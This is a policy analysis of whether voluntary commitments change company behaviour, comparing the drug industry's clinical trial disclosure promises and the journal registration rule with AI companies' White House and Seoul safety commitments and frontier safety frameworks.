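# Do Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Change Company Behavior Before Binding Law? Evidence from Drug Industry Self-Regulation

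## What voluntary commitments are and how to tell whether they changed anything

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or trade group makes without being legally required to. Drug companies have promised to list their clinical trials in public databases, disclose the results and advertise their medicines honestly. AI companies began making safety promises to governments in 2023, when seven of them made commitments to the White House that included testing their most powerful models for dangers. Such promises are often part of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules for its own conduct and sometimes enforces them. Binding law differs because a public authority or court can punish a company that breaks it.

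The drug industry's promises are roughly twenty years older than the AI industry's, and researchers have spent much of that time checking them. Their findings depend on how medicines reach the market and on what counts as a promise working.

### How medicines and AI models reach the public

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people to learn whether it is safe and whether it works. Each trial follows a written plan, called the protocol, and a new drug goes through a series of phases. According to *The Basics*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), phase I trials look for side effects in 20 to 80 people, phase II trials test whether the drug works in 100 to 300 people, and phase III trials confirm its effects in 1,000 to 3,000 people. Many trials randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, an inactive lookalike. In a double-blind trial, neither the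 patients nor the research team know who got which.

The company runs these tests, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data but does not test the drugs itself (FDA, *Development & Approval Process*). With rare exceptions, a new drug needs FDA approval before anyone may sell it. Approval means that the agency has judged the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks for a particular use. A company seeking approval has to report all its phase II and III trials, including failures, so *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) treats the FDA's files as a complete record. But the agency had no control over which of those trials the company published, and doctors mostly read journals. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces this gap between reported and published trials through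 two decades of medical debate.

Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect whether it gets published. The best-known case is antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) summarizes an earlier comparison by Turner's group of FDA files and journal articles on 74 trials. The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive, because 22 of the 36 negative or questionable trials were never published and most of the other 14 were presented as successes. The drugs' average advantage over placebo looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, so even a doctor who had read every published article would have overestimated it.

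Negative results usually go missing because researchers decide not to submit them to journals, and sometimes because a manufacturer holds them back. In a follow-up study that McGauran and colleagues cite, journals had rejected only six of 124 unpublished studies. Germany's institute for assessing treatments knew of 16 trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, with at least 4,600 patients, but Pfizer refused to supply much of the data. The institute could analyze data on only about 1,600 patients, so it declined to reach a verdict. After bad publicity, Pfizer handed over most of the reports, and the institute concluded that no benefit had been proven. The problem persists. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives*, a recent study of leading medical journals, cites an estimate that only 53% of completed trials are ever published.

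Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on instruction. The company trains a model on large amounts of data, tests it, decides whether the results are good enough and sells access to it. The testing includes red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do something harmful. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that under such policies the company defines what safety means, evaluates whether it meets its own standard and interprets the results. In the drug industry, the FDA is responsible for the evaluation and interpretation.

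### A short timeline

The drug dates below come from Turner and colleagues, Fernández-González and the news service HealthDay. The AI dates come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and, for 2026, *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

- 1997: A US law requires registration of trials for serious or life-threatening conditions.
- 2000: The US government opens the registry ClinicalTrials.gov.
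- June 2004: New York's attorney general sues GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant Paxil.
- September 2004: Leading medical journals announce that they will publish only registered trials.
- January 2005: The international drug industry federation issues a joint position on trial disclosure.
- September 2005: The journals' rule takes effect.
- May 2006: The World Health Organization launches a portal that links trial registries.
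- 2007: A second US law widens registration and requires companies to report results.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies sign the White House commitments.
- September 2023: Eight more companies sign them.
- November 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- May 2024: AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- July 2024: Apple signs the White House commitments.
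- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI promise outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.
- September 2026: Microsoft AI publishes a draft code of conduct for its models.

### Signing, publishing, acting and changing

Four claims about a company's voluntary commitment are easy to confuse: that the company signed it, published a policy, acted as promised, and acted differently because of the promise. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next.

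It is easy to check whether a company signed a commitment, but a signature doesn't show that the company kept it. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. About a year and a half later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that had not published one. This was among the easiest promises to keep, because it required only a document.

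A company can also have a policy on paper without following it. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* gives an example from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code. In Canada, independent auditors checked whether a plant had all the parts of the required management system, but not how much it polluted. Of 137 European voluntary agreements that the European Commission studied in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require monitoring at all. The White House commitments have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies never undertook to show evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping a promise in private or ignoring it.

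Proof that a company acted as promised doesn't show that the promise influenced it. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments publicly report what their models can do, which is full compliance on that one item. But any company with a model to sell would do the same, and Wang and colleagues attribute the result to market forces.

### The baseline problem

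To tell whether a promise changed anything, we would have to compare what the company did with the baseline, which is what it would have done without the promise. Nobody can observe the baseline, so people usually measure the compliance rate instead, which is the share of promised actions that the company carried out. But a promise with a high compliance rate can change a company's behavior less than one with a low rate.

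In an invented example, two AI companies each promise to send every new model to outside testers, and each then releases 20 models. Company A sends 16, a compliance rate of 80%, but it would have sent the same 16 without the promise because its biggest customers had always insisted on outside tests. Company B sends eight, a rate of 40%, and would have sent none without the promise. The promises therefore led to eight additional tests at B and none at A, even though A's compliance rate was twice as high.

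Harrison sets out three standards for judging a voluntary program, each harder to apply than the one before: change since some reference year, change relative to what would have happened anyway, and change relative to what a different policy, such as a regulation, would have achieved. Critics of regulation tend to measure it against complete compliance, while supporters of a voluntary program tend to count any improvement as a success. Counting any improvement is fair if the only alternative is to do nothing. If a law is a realistic alternative, evaluators have to compare the program with the law as it would work in practice.

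### Three ways to estimate the baseline

Researchers have to estimate the baseline by comparing conduct before and after a date, companies that signed with companies that did not, or promised actions with similar actions that nobody promised. Pollution programs are useful for seeing how well these comparisons work, because US law requires firms to report their toxic releases whether or not they have joined a program.

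A before-and-after comparison misleads when a trend was already under way. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a program called 33/50, which challenged firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. By 1995 releases had fallen 55%, and many people, including the EPA, cited this as proof of what voluntary programs can do. Harrison pointed out that the EPA had counted from 1988, three years before the program existed, and that more than a quarter of the reduction came before the launch. Counting from 1990, the reduction is 47%, and it drops to 32% without the firms that had declined to join. Other rules also contributed, since two chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, made up 27% of the reductions after 1990.

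The antidepressant record has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files on four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, to check how often journal articles on negative trials agreed with the FDA's verdict. The share was 47% (seven of 15 trials), up from 11% for the older drugs. The journals' registration rule and the 2007 law both came between the two groups of approvals, and Turner and colleagues conclude that policy changes like these probably played a major role. They also concede that much of the improvement might have happened anyway, because antidepressants drew so many lawsuits and critical articles in those years.

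Comparing signatories with non-signatories removes any trend that both groups share. Participants in the 33/50 program cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, and non-participants cut theirs by 36%. The extra 19 percentage points among participants equal 11% of all 1990 releases. Harrison concludes that the program's real effect was even smaller, because better companies choose to sign. A firm that already plans to cut its pollution loses nothing by joining and gets a certificate. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also raise the possibility that a program simply lets firms take credit for reductions they already expect.

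Something similar may be true in AI. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average when Wang and colleagues graded them, against about 45% for the eight that signed that September. The two-month head start hardly explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the grading. Wang and colleagues guess that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would raise the same problem, and probably a worse version of it.

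Statistical adjustment can correct some of this error. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2008), in *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, used confidential census data to build a comparison group for two US climate programs and adjusted for factors that affect a firm's decision to join. They put the effect on firms' energy spending at no more than 10%, and probably below 5%. Comparisons can also understate a program's effect if firms outside it see it as a warning that regulation is coming and clean up too. For 33/50, Harrison looks first to other explanations, since firms were making deep cuts before the program began.

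The remaining comparison is between work a company promised to do and similar work it did not promise. This avoids the problem that companies choose whether to sign, because both kinds of work have the same managers and budget. Its weakness is that a company can shift attention from one task to another. If it moves three testers from unpromised work to promised work, the gap between the two grows by six testers even though the company has hired nobody. Harrison describes a similar shift in Canada, where the law requires firms to report their releases but leaves most reductions voluntary. The total weight of on-site releases fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but after adjusting for how toxic each substance was, the total rose by 9%.

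### Why a company might keep a promise that nobody enforces

Breaking a public promise can damage a company's reputation with the public and with officials. Customers may favor a supplier that meets the standard, or refuse to buy from one that does not. Staff may object to working for an employer that ignores its own safety policy, and the most skilled can easily leave. Precautions can reduce a company's liability if its product later injures someone. The threat of law also gives a whole industry a reason to follow a voluntary code, since legislators who see the code working may feel less need for a statute.

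That last reason matters a lot to companies. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. Companies' reasons for signing also make it harder to tell what they would have done without the commitment. Customers and staff would press for much of the same conduct if the company had signed nothing, and where companies act out of fear of a law, some of the credit belongs to the legislators who made the threat believable. Asking the companies doesn't settle the question, because a firm that hopes to avoid regulation has good reason to tell regulators that the market already gives it all the incentive it needs.

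## What drug companies and AI companies promised, and in what words

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate until a promise specifies what counts as keeping it. Six details matter most: who must act, what they must do, which products are covered, the deadline, what evidence will show the work was done, and how the promise can change or end. Drug companies left most of these unspecified in their first joint promise about trial results in 2002, but had specified several by 2005. AI companies specified few in 2023 and somewhat more in 2024.

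Five texts contain most of the promises. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade group for large US drug companies, adopted principles on clinical trials in 2002. In January 2005 it joined the European, Japanese and international industry federations in a joint position on disclosing trials. PhRMA and its European counterpart, EFPIA, later agreed on five commitments to share trial data, which took effect in January 2014. The AI texts are the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. The drug industry's advertising codes are separate.

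| | PhRMA principles, 2002 | Joint position, 2005 | Data-sharing commitments, 2014 | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | PhRMA's members | Companies in the four federations | Companies in PhRMA and EFPIA | Seven named companies | 16 named companies, later 20 |
| What they must do | Communicate "meaningful results" of controlled trials | List trials in a public registry and post results in a public database | Share data with approved researchers, publish report synopses, submit major trials to journals | Eight things, including testing models and reporting on them | Set risk limits, stay within them and publish a safety framework |
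| Which products | Drugs approved for sale | Registry: all but exploratory trials. Results: drugs on sale in at least one country | Mostly medicines and uses approved in the US and EU | Mostly generative models more powerful than any already released | Models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| By when | "Timely" | Registry: 21 days after enrollment starts. Results: generally one year | Synopses within a "reasonable period" after approval | No dates | Framework by the February 2025 summit in France |
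| What evidence | None in the clause on results | Each company's own checks | A public statement that the company has procedures | Public reports on major new models | The published framework, minus sensitive details |
| Change or end | PhRMA revised them in 2004 and 2009 | No provision | No provision, but each company decides how to implement them | Meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | Methods may change if the company publishes its reasons |

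### What PhRMA promised in 2002

Later accounts credit the drug industry with a broader promise than it made. McGauran and colleagues wrote that PhRMA's members promised in 2002 to register all their hypothesis-testing trials (those that check a question researchers fixed in advance) when the trials began, and to disclose summary results. But the clause that PhRMA quoted to Congress in 2004 covers only results. It commits members to "timely communication of meaningful results of controlled clinical trials" of products approved for marketing, whatever the outcome. The clause appears in *Publication and Disclosure Issues in Antidepressant Pediatric Clinical Trials* (2004), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a hearing at which PhRMA vice president Caroline Loew testified.

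Ropes & Gray's *PhRMA Update Calls for Expanded Disclosure of Study Results* (2009), a law firm's summary, confirms that even the 2004 version did not require companies to register a trial at its start. The mistake probably comes from a separate PhRMA proposal on registration, which McGauran and colleagues cite alongside the principles. FDAnews' *Industry Group Calls for Members to Publish All Trial Results* gives that proposal's deadlines as July 1 and September 13, the same as in the joint position of January 2005. Anyone who relied on the later account would blame companies in 2003 for breaking a promise they had not yet made. At that time, the duty to register came from the 1997 law, which covered only some trials.

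The promise about results was also weaker than it sounds. A company could "communicate" a result through a journal article, a talk or poster at a conference, or a website. Loew conceded that the alternatives to journals often reached only a limited audience, such as the doctors at one meeting. PhRMA did not define "timely", and a company could decide that a disappointing trial had not shown anything "meaningful" enough to report.

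In June 2004 PhRMA's executive committee left members less room by adding that they would publish the results of all hypothesis-testing trials of marketed drugs. It also planned a public database, to open that October, for trials completed since October 2002. These promises covered drugs on sale for any use, so a company that sold an antidepressant for adults would have to post a failed trial of it in children. They didn't cover trials of drugs that regulators never approved for anyone.

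Alan Goldhammer, who handled regulatory affairs at PhRMA, said the new guidelines mostly reflected protocols already in place, according to Park's *PhRMA urges more disclosure*. If so, companies could have complied fully while barely changing what they did. Critics quoted in California Healthline's *PhRMA Announces Plans To Launch Voluntary Clinical Trial Registry Web Site* objected that the database plan did not specify when and how companies would report their trials. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called the plan "too little, too late".

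### The joint position of January 2005

Four months after the hearing, the industry federations answered much of that criticism. The Institute of Medicine's *Developing a National Registry of Pharmacologic and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2006) reprints their joint position in full. Companies would list every trial except exploratory ones in a free public registry within 21 days of starting to enroll patients. They would post results within a year of the drug's first approval or, for later trials, within a year of the trial's completion. Each trial would carry a unique number so that readers could match its registry entry to its results.

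These terms were specific enough for an outsider to check much of what companies did. But they were looser than the rule leading medical journals had announced the previous September, which required companies to register a trial before the first patient enrolled. The federations also let a company delay posting results if posting them would compromise publication in a journal. If a drug had failed in development, its maker was only "encouraged" to post medically important results "if possible". The federations used an international statistical guideline to define exploratory trials, but each company would apply the definition to its own trials.

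The federations asked companies for little evidence that they were following the standards. They said companies "should establish a process of verification" and encouraged them to make public how they would follow the standards, but did not provide for an outside audit or a penalty. At the 2004 hearing, the American Medical Association had proposed a much stronger check, under which the ethics boards that approve research on people would refuse to approve any trial that was not in a public registry, so a company could not have started an unregistered trial.

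PhRMA extended its promise again in 2009. Its revised *Principles on Conduct of Clinical Trials and Communication of Clinical Trial Results* committed members to register all trials in patients and to post summary results, including those for drugs they had stopped developing. Ropes & Gray point out that the 2007 law already required many of the same things, so a company that kept this promise might simply have been obeying the law. However, PhRMA's members also agreed to do some things before the law required them.

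### The dispute over five registry fields

The joint position left open how much a registry entry had to reveal. Companies agreed to provide enough information for a patient to find a trial and enroll in it, including a short title, the disease, the trial's location and a contact. They would also state the type of treatment, such as "drug" or "vaccine", but the minimum list did not include the drug's name, the number of patients or the outcome the trial would measure.

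In April 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought companies, journal editors and registry managers together to agree on a standard entry. The meeting produced a list of 20 items. Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, describes what followed. The industry accepted 15 of them but objected to automatic public disclosure of the other five:

- the official scientific title;
- the intervention, meaning the treatment under study;
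- the target number of patients;
- the primary outcome, the main measure by which the trial will succeed or fail;
- the key secondary outcomes.

Companies argued that these details could show competitors what they were developing and weaken the incentive to invest in new medicines. For some trials, they proposed placing the five items in escrow with a third party, which would release them to the public later or not at all. Journal editors could still see the items when a company submitted an article.

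The Ottawa Group, an international coalition of more than 100 researchers and organizations, wanted sponsors to disclose much more. Its statement called on them to publish the details of each trial's protocol at the start, any amendments as they were made, and the results at the end. No drug company had signed it by October 2005. Krleža-Jerić, a member of the group, points out that only ten of the 20 items described the trial itself, since nine were administrative and one was an identification number. The industry wanted to withhold half of those ten. With those withheld, readers would have learned, for example, that a company was recruiting certain breast cancer patients for a certain type of study, but not which drug it was testing or what it hoped to find.

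The primary outcome was the most important of the five. Suppose a company tests whether a drug reduces depression after eight weeks and finds no effect, but patients sleep a little better. The company can publish the trial as a successful study of sleep if nobody outside it knows the original plan. Such switches were common. McGauran and colleagues cite comparisons of protocols with published articles in which researchers had added, dropped or changed primary outcomes in about 40% to 60% of cases.

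Escrow would have let journal editors catch such a switch, which is a point in the industry's favor. But it would not have helped a doctor looking at a trial that never reached a journal, and nobody had settled who would decide when secrecy was justified. The WHO's position was at first less firm than the Ottawa Group's. In the document from its April meeting, the WHO acknowledged that companies might wish to delay releasing the five items, while its proposal that autumn required a company to give the WHO all 20 items before it could obtain a trial number. In May 2006 the WHO called for all 20 items to be public from the time of registration.

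### Sharing data on request

By 2013 the argument had moved from summaries to the underlying data. A summary might report that 8% of patients had a certain side effect, while patient-level data would let another researcher see who those patients were in medical terms and redo the analysis. In the text known as PhRMA's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, the US and European federations made five commitments. Companies would:

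- share patient-level data, study-level data and protocols with qualified researchers who asked for them;
- publish at least the synopses of the clinical study reports they submit to regulators, once a medicine wins approval;
- work with regulators on a way to give trial participants a factual summary of the results;
- certify on a public website that they have policies and procedures for carrying out the commitments;
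- consider all their trials for publication and, at a minimum, submit the results of all phase III trials to journals.

The commitment to publish went further than the 2005 joint position because it included drugs that companies had abandoned. The commitment to share data was more limited. Companies would share what was "necessary for conducting legitimate research" and would each set up a review board that included outsiders. Gaffney (2013), in *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency*, noted that companies could interpret "qualified" and "legitimate" in different ways. They could also refuse requests from competitors or from anyone whose research might help a competing drug win approval. When the commitments took effect, EFPIA (2014) said researchers could request data on new medicines approved after January 1, 2014, but most of the drugs patients were taking at the time had been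 approved earlier.

The promises also required companies to provide little evidence. A company had to certify that it had procedures for handling requests but not report how many it granted, so it could publish a truthful certificate even if it rejected every request.

### The White House commitments

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments:

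- test models for dangers, including biological and cyber risks, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- invest in security to protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned;
- give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
- develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
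- prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI systems that help address society's greatest challenges.

Some of these commitments include useful detail. The companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new model within scope, covering the safety tests they had run and the model's main limitations. But Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, observe that the commitments do not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one. The companies also agreed to release model weights "only when intended", without saying how they would decide. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in its report and release the model without breaking any of the eight commitments.

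The July text was also narrow in scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few other released models as examples of that frontier. It included no test for "overall" power, although one model may be better at programming and another at biology. The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, the commitments soon covered nearly every major model. If the frontier moves with each release, they cover only models more powerful than all earlier ones.

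The text that eight more companies signed in September applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. If a company's best model ranks tenth in the world and it releases one that ranks sixth, the September text covers the new model, but the July text doesn't if its frontier moves as better models come out. The change made sense because most of the new signatories, such as Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, and under the July wording they might have promised almost nothing about their own models. Neither version covers a smaller, cheaper model that a company releases after its best one, however many people use it.

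The companies said that they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This rules out an early expiry date, but "intended" is weaker than a promise to continue, and the companies did not specify whose regulations would count. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A company could argue that these rules ended its commitments everywhere, and a critic could reply that an American commitment should last until there is an American law.

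### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments covered what a company must do about a dangerous model, which the White House text had left out. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to assess whether a model had reached those thresholds. If they could not bring the risk back below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. The drug texts contain nothing comparable, because regulators already decide whether a drug may go on sale.

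The scope was broader than in July 2023 because it included models that merely matched the most advanced ones. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. But each company set its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judged whether its models had crossed them. It could keep details private if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It could also change its approach if it announced the change and gave reasons.

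Three companies had published frameworks before the summit, so the Seoul text partly spread an existing practice. Anthropic based the structure of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would reach level 3 and need stronger security and stricter limits on its use. Anthropic promised to test for this each time it increased effective computing power fourfold during training, and at least every three months. It also promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

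OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue to develop it only if the risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's framework, published days before the Seoul summit, was more tentative. It listed capability levels that would call for extra protection and said the company *aimed* to test models after each sixfold increase in effective computing power.

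Other companies wrote frameworks after signing. In February 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic outcomes if it could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely," Meta could reasonably say that its model did not meet the definition if a rival's model already gave the same help to someone building a weapon. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so past conduct can be judged fairly only against the version in force at the time.

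### When nobody can establish a breach

Under the joint position of 2005, a drug company had to submit a trial to a registry within 21 days of starting to enroll patients. If it enrolled its first patient on March 1 and submitted the trial 40 days later, on April 10, it was 19 days late. The company might have a good excuse, but it couldn't deny missing the deadline.

In the White House commitments, AI companies promised to prioritize research on risks to society. If a company cut the team doing that research from 40 people to 10, it could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the 10 were working on the most important problems, that other teams had taken over some of the work, or that the research was still a priority compared with something else. The company never promised a budget, a number of staff or a ranking of its priorities, so a critic could call the cut unwise but couldn't show that it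 broke the promise.

PhRMA's promise of "timely communication of meaningful results" is also vague, and about as hard to breach as a promise to prioritize research. AI companies, by contrast, promised in Seoul to publish a framework by a set date, so researchers could later count the signatories that had broken the promise.

Outsiders can check a precisely worded promise only if they can see the relevant facts. Anthropic's promise to test after each fourfold increase in computing power is precise, but companies rarely disclose how much computing power they have used at each stage of training. The 21-day rule is similarly hard to check, because someone who searches a registry and finds no entry may not know whether the company ignored the rule, classified the trial as exploratory, or never ran a trial.

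### The case for flexible wording

A promise can reasonably leave some details open. The White House text describes the testing of AI models as an open area of scientific inquiry, and many of the tests that companies used in 2023 are now too easy to reveal much about a new model. A company that had promised to keep using one of them would be wasting effort. Some exceptions also protect people. A trial of a rare disease may include 25 patients or fewer, and someone might identify them even after the company removed their names. An AI company that published every detail of a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

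A precise rule can also lead companies to do the minimum. ClinicalTrials.gov had fields for much of the information the Ottawa Group wanted, but Krleža-Jerić reports that some companies left them empty or filled them with meaningless entries. A simple count of entries would have included the meaningless ones. A broader duty to describe the trial clearly would have been harder to measure but closer to what readers needed.

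Stricter wording may also discourage companies from signing. No drug company endorsed the Ottawa Statement, even though doing so would not have obliged it to start registering everything immediately. Federations across the world, by contrast, backed the industry's own position. But if companies will sign only commitments to do what they already do, a long list of signatures adds little, and Goldhammer's description of the 2004 guidelines suggests that this was partly true of PhRMA.

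The arguments for flexibility are strongest for methods, such as which test to run or which data to withhold. They are much weaker for leaving out deadlines or records, since a company can use its judgment and still report what it decided. The Seoul signatories accepted a form of such reporting when they agreed to explain changes to their approach in public. According to Gaffney, PhRMA's president, John Castellani, told reporters in 2013 that companies would have to disclose any data requests they rejected, and that this would prevent abuse of words like "legitimate", but the published commitments do not require this disclosure.

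## Why drug companies began to register their trials

US law has required drug companies to register many of their trials since 1997, but in 2002 they registered only about half of the cancer trials it covered. Registrations surged in the late summer of 2005, as leading medical journals prepared to reject reports of unregistered trials. Around that time, companies also faced a fraud lawsuit, a drug safety scandal and bills in Congress, and they had made their own promises. These other pressures make it harder to isolate the effect of the journals' rule.

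### A law without a penalty

Section 113 of the FDA Modernization Act of 1997 required companies to register trials that tested whether a drug worked against a serious or life-threatening disease. They had to register each trial within 21 days of starting to enroll patients. The requirement covered only trials under an investigational new drug application, which a company files with the FDA before testing an unapproved drug on people. Congress mainly wanted to help sick people find trials they could join. Vedantam (2004), in *Drugmakers Prefer Silence On Test Data*, reported that the FDA interpreted "serious" broadly, to include arthritis, depression and diabetes as well as cancer and AIDS.

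FDA figures showed how poorly companies followed the law. In a letter from the House Committee on Government Reform (2004), Representative Henry Waxman told PhRMA's president that companies had registered 49% of the cancer trials the law covered between January and September 2002. Government sponsors had registered 91% of theirs. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that when the FDA looked again at May to July 2004, companies had registered 66% of required trials and the NIH 95%. Cancer may have been one of the fields with better compliance, since a preliminary FDA review in 2004 put the registration rate for some other serious diseases in the single digits.

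Companies had plenty of chances to learn about the duty. The FDA issued guidance on it four times between 2000 and 2004 and sent drug companies more than 2,000 letters. It also put a reminder in the minutes of its meetings with companies at the end of phase II. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's senior reviewer of cancer drugs, told Congress that the agency had tried to find out why companies weren't registering their trials and had no good explanation.

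The companies' explanations were weak. PhRMA told Waxman's staff that many of its members listed trials on PhRMA's website, but Waxman found that the list generally didn't tell patients whom to contact. Forest Laboratories had registered no trials at all. Its spokesman told Vedantam that the law didn't apply where other drugs for the disease already existed, but an FDA official said the law contained no such exception. PhRMA's Alan Goldhammer said he had heard anecdotally that companies were now complying fully, but the FDA official said she had seen no big increase in their monthly submissions.

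The statute set no penalties, and FDA officials said it did not explicitly authorize them to act against violators, so companies could treat it much like a voluntary commitment. The NIH's high compliance rate under the same law suggests that filling in the form was not what stopped companies. Kay Dickersin, a researcher who had sought unpublished trial data for two decades, said that companies wanted to control their data and that some feared leaking trade secrets or losing patients to a competitor's trial.

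Waxman took the 49% as a bad sign for the voluntary registry that companies were then proposing. He doubted that companies would give more information to a registry they could ignore when they would not give basic enrollment details to one the law required them to use.

### The Paxil suit

In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. He alleged that the company had run five studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children and disclosed only the most favorable one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. The suit also claimed that the undisclosed data showed that Paxil worked no better than a placebo in young patients and might make suicidal thoughts more likely, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*. The FDA had not approved Paxil for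 children, but Spitzer said sales representatives had encouraged doctors to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. He sued under consumer protection and fraud law, so he did not need the 1997 law.

GlaxoSmithKline settled in August. It paid New York $2.5 million and agreed to post on its website summaries of the results of all its trials since December 2000. It denied fraud and said it was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the settlement accepted disclosure policies the company had been working on for months, even before the suit. If so, the suit may have sped up a change the company was already planning.

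But promising to post results after a trial ends is different from registering the trial before it begins, because readers of a list of results cannot tell that a trial is missing unless they know from another source that it took place. The settlement also bound only one company. Eli Lilly had also announced that it would post its results, but *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (Psychiatric News, 2004) reported no evidence yet of a "bandwagon".

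At the end of September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx. Trial lawyers accused Merck of concealing negative results, much as Spitzer had accused GlaxoSmithKline, another of the largest drug companies.

### The journal editors' rule

The editors' committee, which included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *Lancet*, announced its rule in September 2004, between the Paxil settlement and the Vioxx withdrawal. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restated that the journals would consider a trial that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Researchers had until September 13, 2005 to register trials already under way.

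The rule was broader than the 1997 law. It covered trials of drugs, surgery and devices, for any disease and in any country, as long as they compared groups of patients. It exempted phase I trials, and editors would decide case by case whether to exempt other early trials meant mainly to guide further research. It did not require anyone to disclose results.

The rule gave companies a reason to register even the trials that would later embarrass them. A company does not know whether a drug will work when it enrolls the first patient, but it has to register the trial then if it wants to be able to publish a success in the *Lancet*. If the drug fails, the trial is already on the public record. If companies had been allowed to register trials after seeing the results, they would have registered mostly successes.

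Few people seem to have realized how much trial registration the law already required. In July 2004 Vedantam told the editor of *JAMA*, Catherine DeAngelis, about the 1997 law. She was helping to lead the editors' effort, but she said, "That's a surprise to me," and asked why nobody enforced it. She thought a registry enforced by the government would be far better than private incentives.

In May 2005 the editors tightened the rule by adopting the World Health Organization's 20 items, including the five that the industry wanted the option to keep secret. They also said they would reject entries with empty or uninformative fields. Some companies had been writing "investigational drug" where the drug's name belonged, which the editors complained about without naming the companies.

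### The summer of 2005

In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) of the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, compared its contents on May 20 and October 11, before and after the September deadline. The number of registered studies rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The number of companies with trials in the registry rose from 328 to 575, and by October these companies included all 20 of the drug companies with the highest US sales.

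Nearly all of the growth came in the last nine weeks. The National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (2005) reported almost 13,900 studies on August 8, only about 750 more than 11 weeks earlier. The registry then gained about 8,800 over the next nine weeks. Zarin and colleagues' weekly counts show a spike in the weeks just before and after September 13.

Some of the spike was a backlog, because the deadline applied to every ongoing trial at once. To see whether registration continued after the deadline, we can add counts from *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007). The table covers interventional trials, in which researchers assign patients to a treatment instead of just observing them.

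| Who registered the trials | Jan 2005 | May 20, 2005 | Oct 11, 2005 | Jan 2006 | Jan 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,715 | 2,064 | 4,734 | 5,714 | 9,273 |
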